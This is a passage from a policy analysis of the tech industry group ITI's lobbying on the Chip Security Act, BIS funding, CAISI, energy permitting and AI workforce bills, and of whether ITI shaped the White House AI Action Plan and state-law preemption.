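ITI's case is weaker on who should set the rules. Flynn argued that Congress should give BIS direction and resources instead of fixing the details of export controls in statute, but the committee's text already lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism and limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". The disagreement over sales is harder to settle. Some buyers may avoid tracked chips, but officials may allow more exports if they trust the chips will stay where they were sent. Neither side offered much evidence on which effect would be larger.

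Flynn supported other parts of enforcement, backing a $215 million (about 90 percent) increase in BIS's budget and five House bills meant to strengthen the agency. The money would pay for enforcement and could also speed up the export licenses that ITI's members wait for.

ITI and the White House both wanted allies to adopt matching controls on chipmaking equipment, but they may differ on what to do if allies refuse. In the Plan, the White House called for new controls on the equipment's components and was willing to pressure allies with tariffs. Flynn warned that unilateral U.S. controls had limited effect because Chinese firms could buy from allied suppliers.

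By November 2026, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defense bill.

### Flynn's other requests to Congress

Several of Flynn's other requests would have Congress fund or make permanent work that the executive branch was already doing. He asked it to "codify and increase funding" for CAISI, which the White House chose in the Plan to lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Writing CAISI into law would protect it from a change of administration. It might also give Congress an existing body to support a national AI standard, although Flynn did not make that connection.

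He was more specific about energy than Oxman had been in July 2025. He said China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than a third of the size of the entire US grid. He supported the High-Capacity Grid Act, the REWIRE Act and, to make data centers more efficient, the Liquid Cooling for AI Act. He also wanted a comprehensive permitting law, whereas the Plan relied mostly on changes that agencies could make themselves. Like Oxman, he did not say which energy sources ITI preferred.

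Flynn endorsed three bills to study how AI was affecting workers. He also said current evidence showed AI "shifting and creating jobs, not replacing them", citing an article based on data from LinkedIn, which is owned by ITI member Microsoft. That is thin support for a broad claim, and the studies he wanted Congress to order could contradict it.

### ITI's influence on the Plan

The overlap between ITI's requests and the Plan does not show that ITI caused any of it. OSTP had more than 10,000 responses to draw on, and ADI had asked for much the same things on purchasing and data. Michael Richards of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also wrote that the Plan reflected many of the "core principles" in the Chamber's March submission. The Plan could resemble both groups' requests without either group having changed its text, especially since the administration already favored light regulation.

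Better evidence of ITI's influence would be a proposal in the Plan that only ITI had made, or a record of how officials drafted the Plan. Neither has come to light. ITI's known requests, such as more training and research, are general ones that many organizations would make.

The White House's later support for preemption is also hard to credit to ITI. ITI had asked for preemption since March 2025, but manufacturers, retailers and the Chamber had also lobbied for the moratorium. Trump himself argued, in a remark that Richards quoted, that with fifty sets of state laws, the most restrictive state "will be the one that rules".
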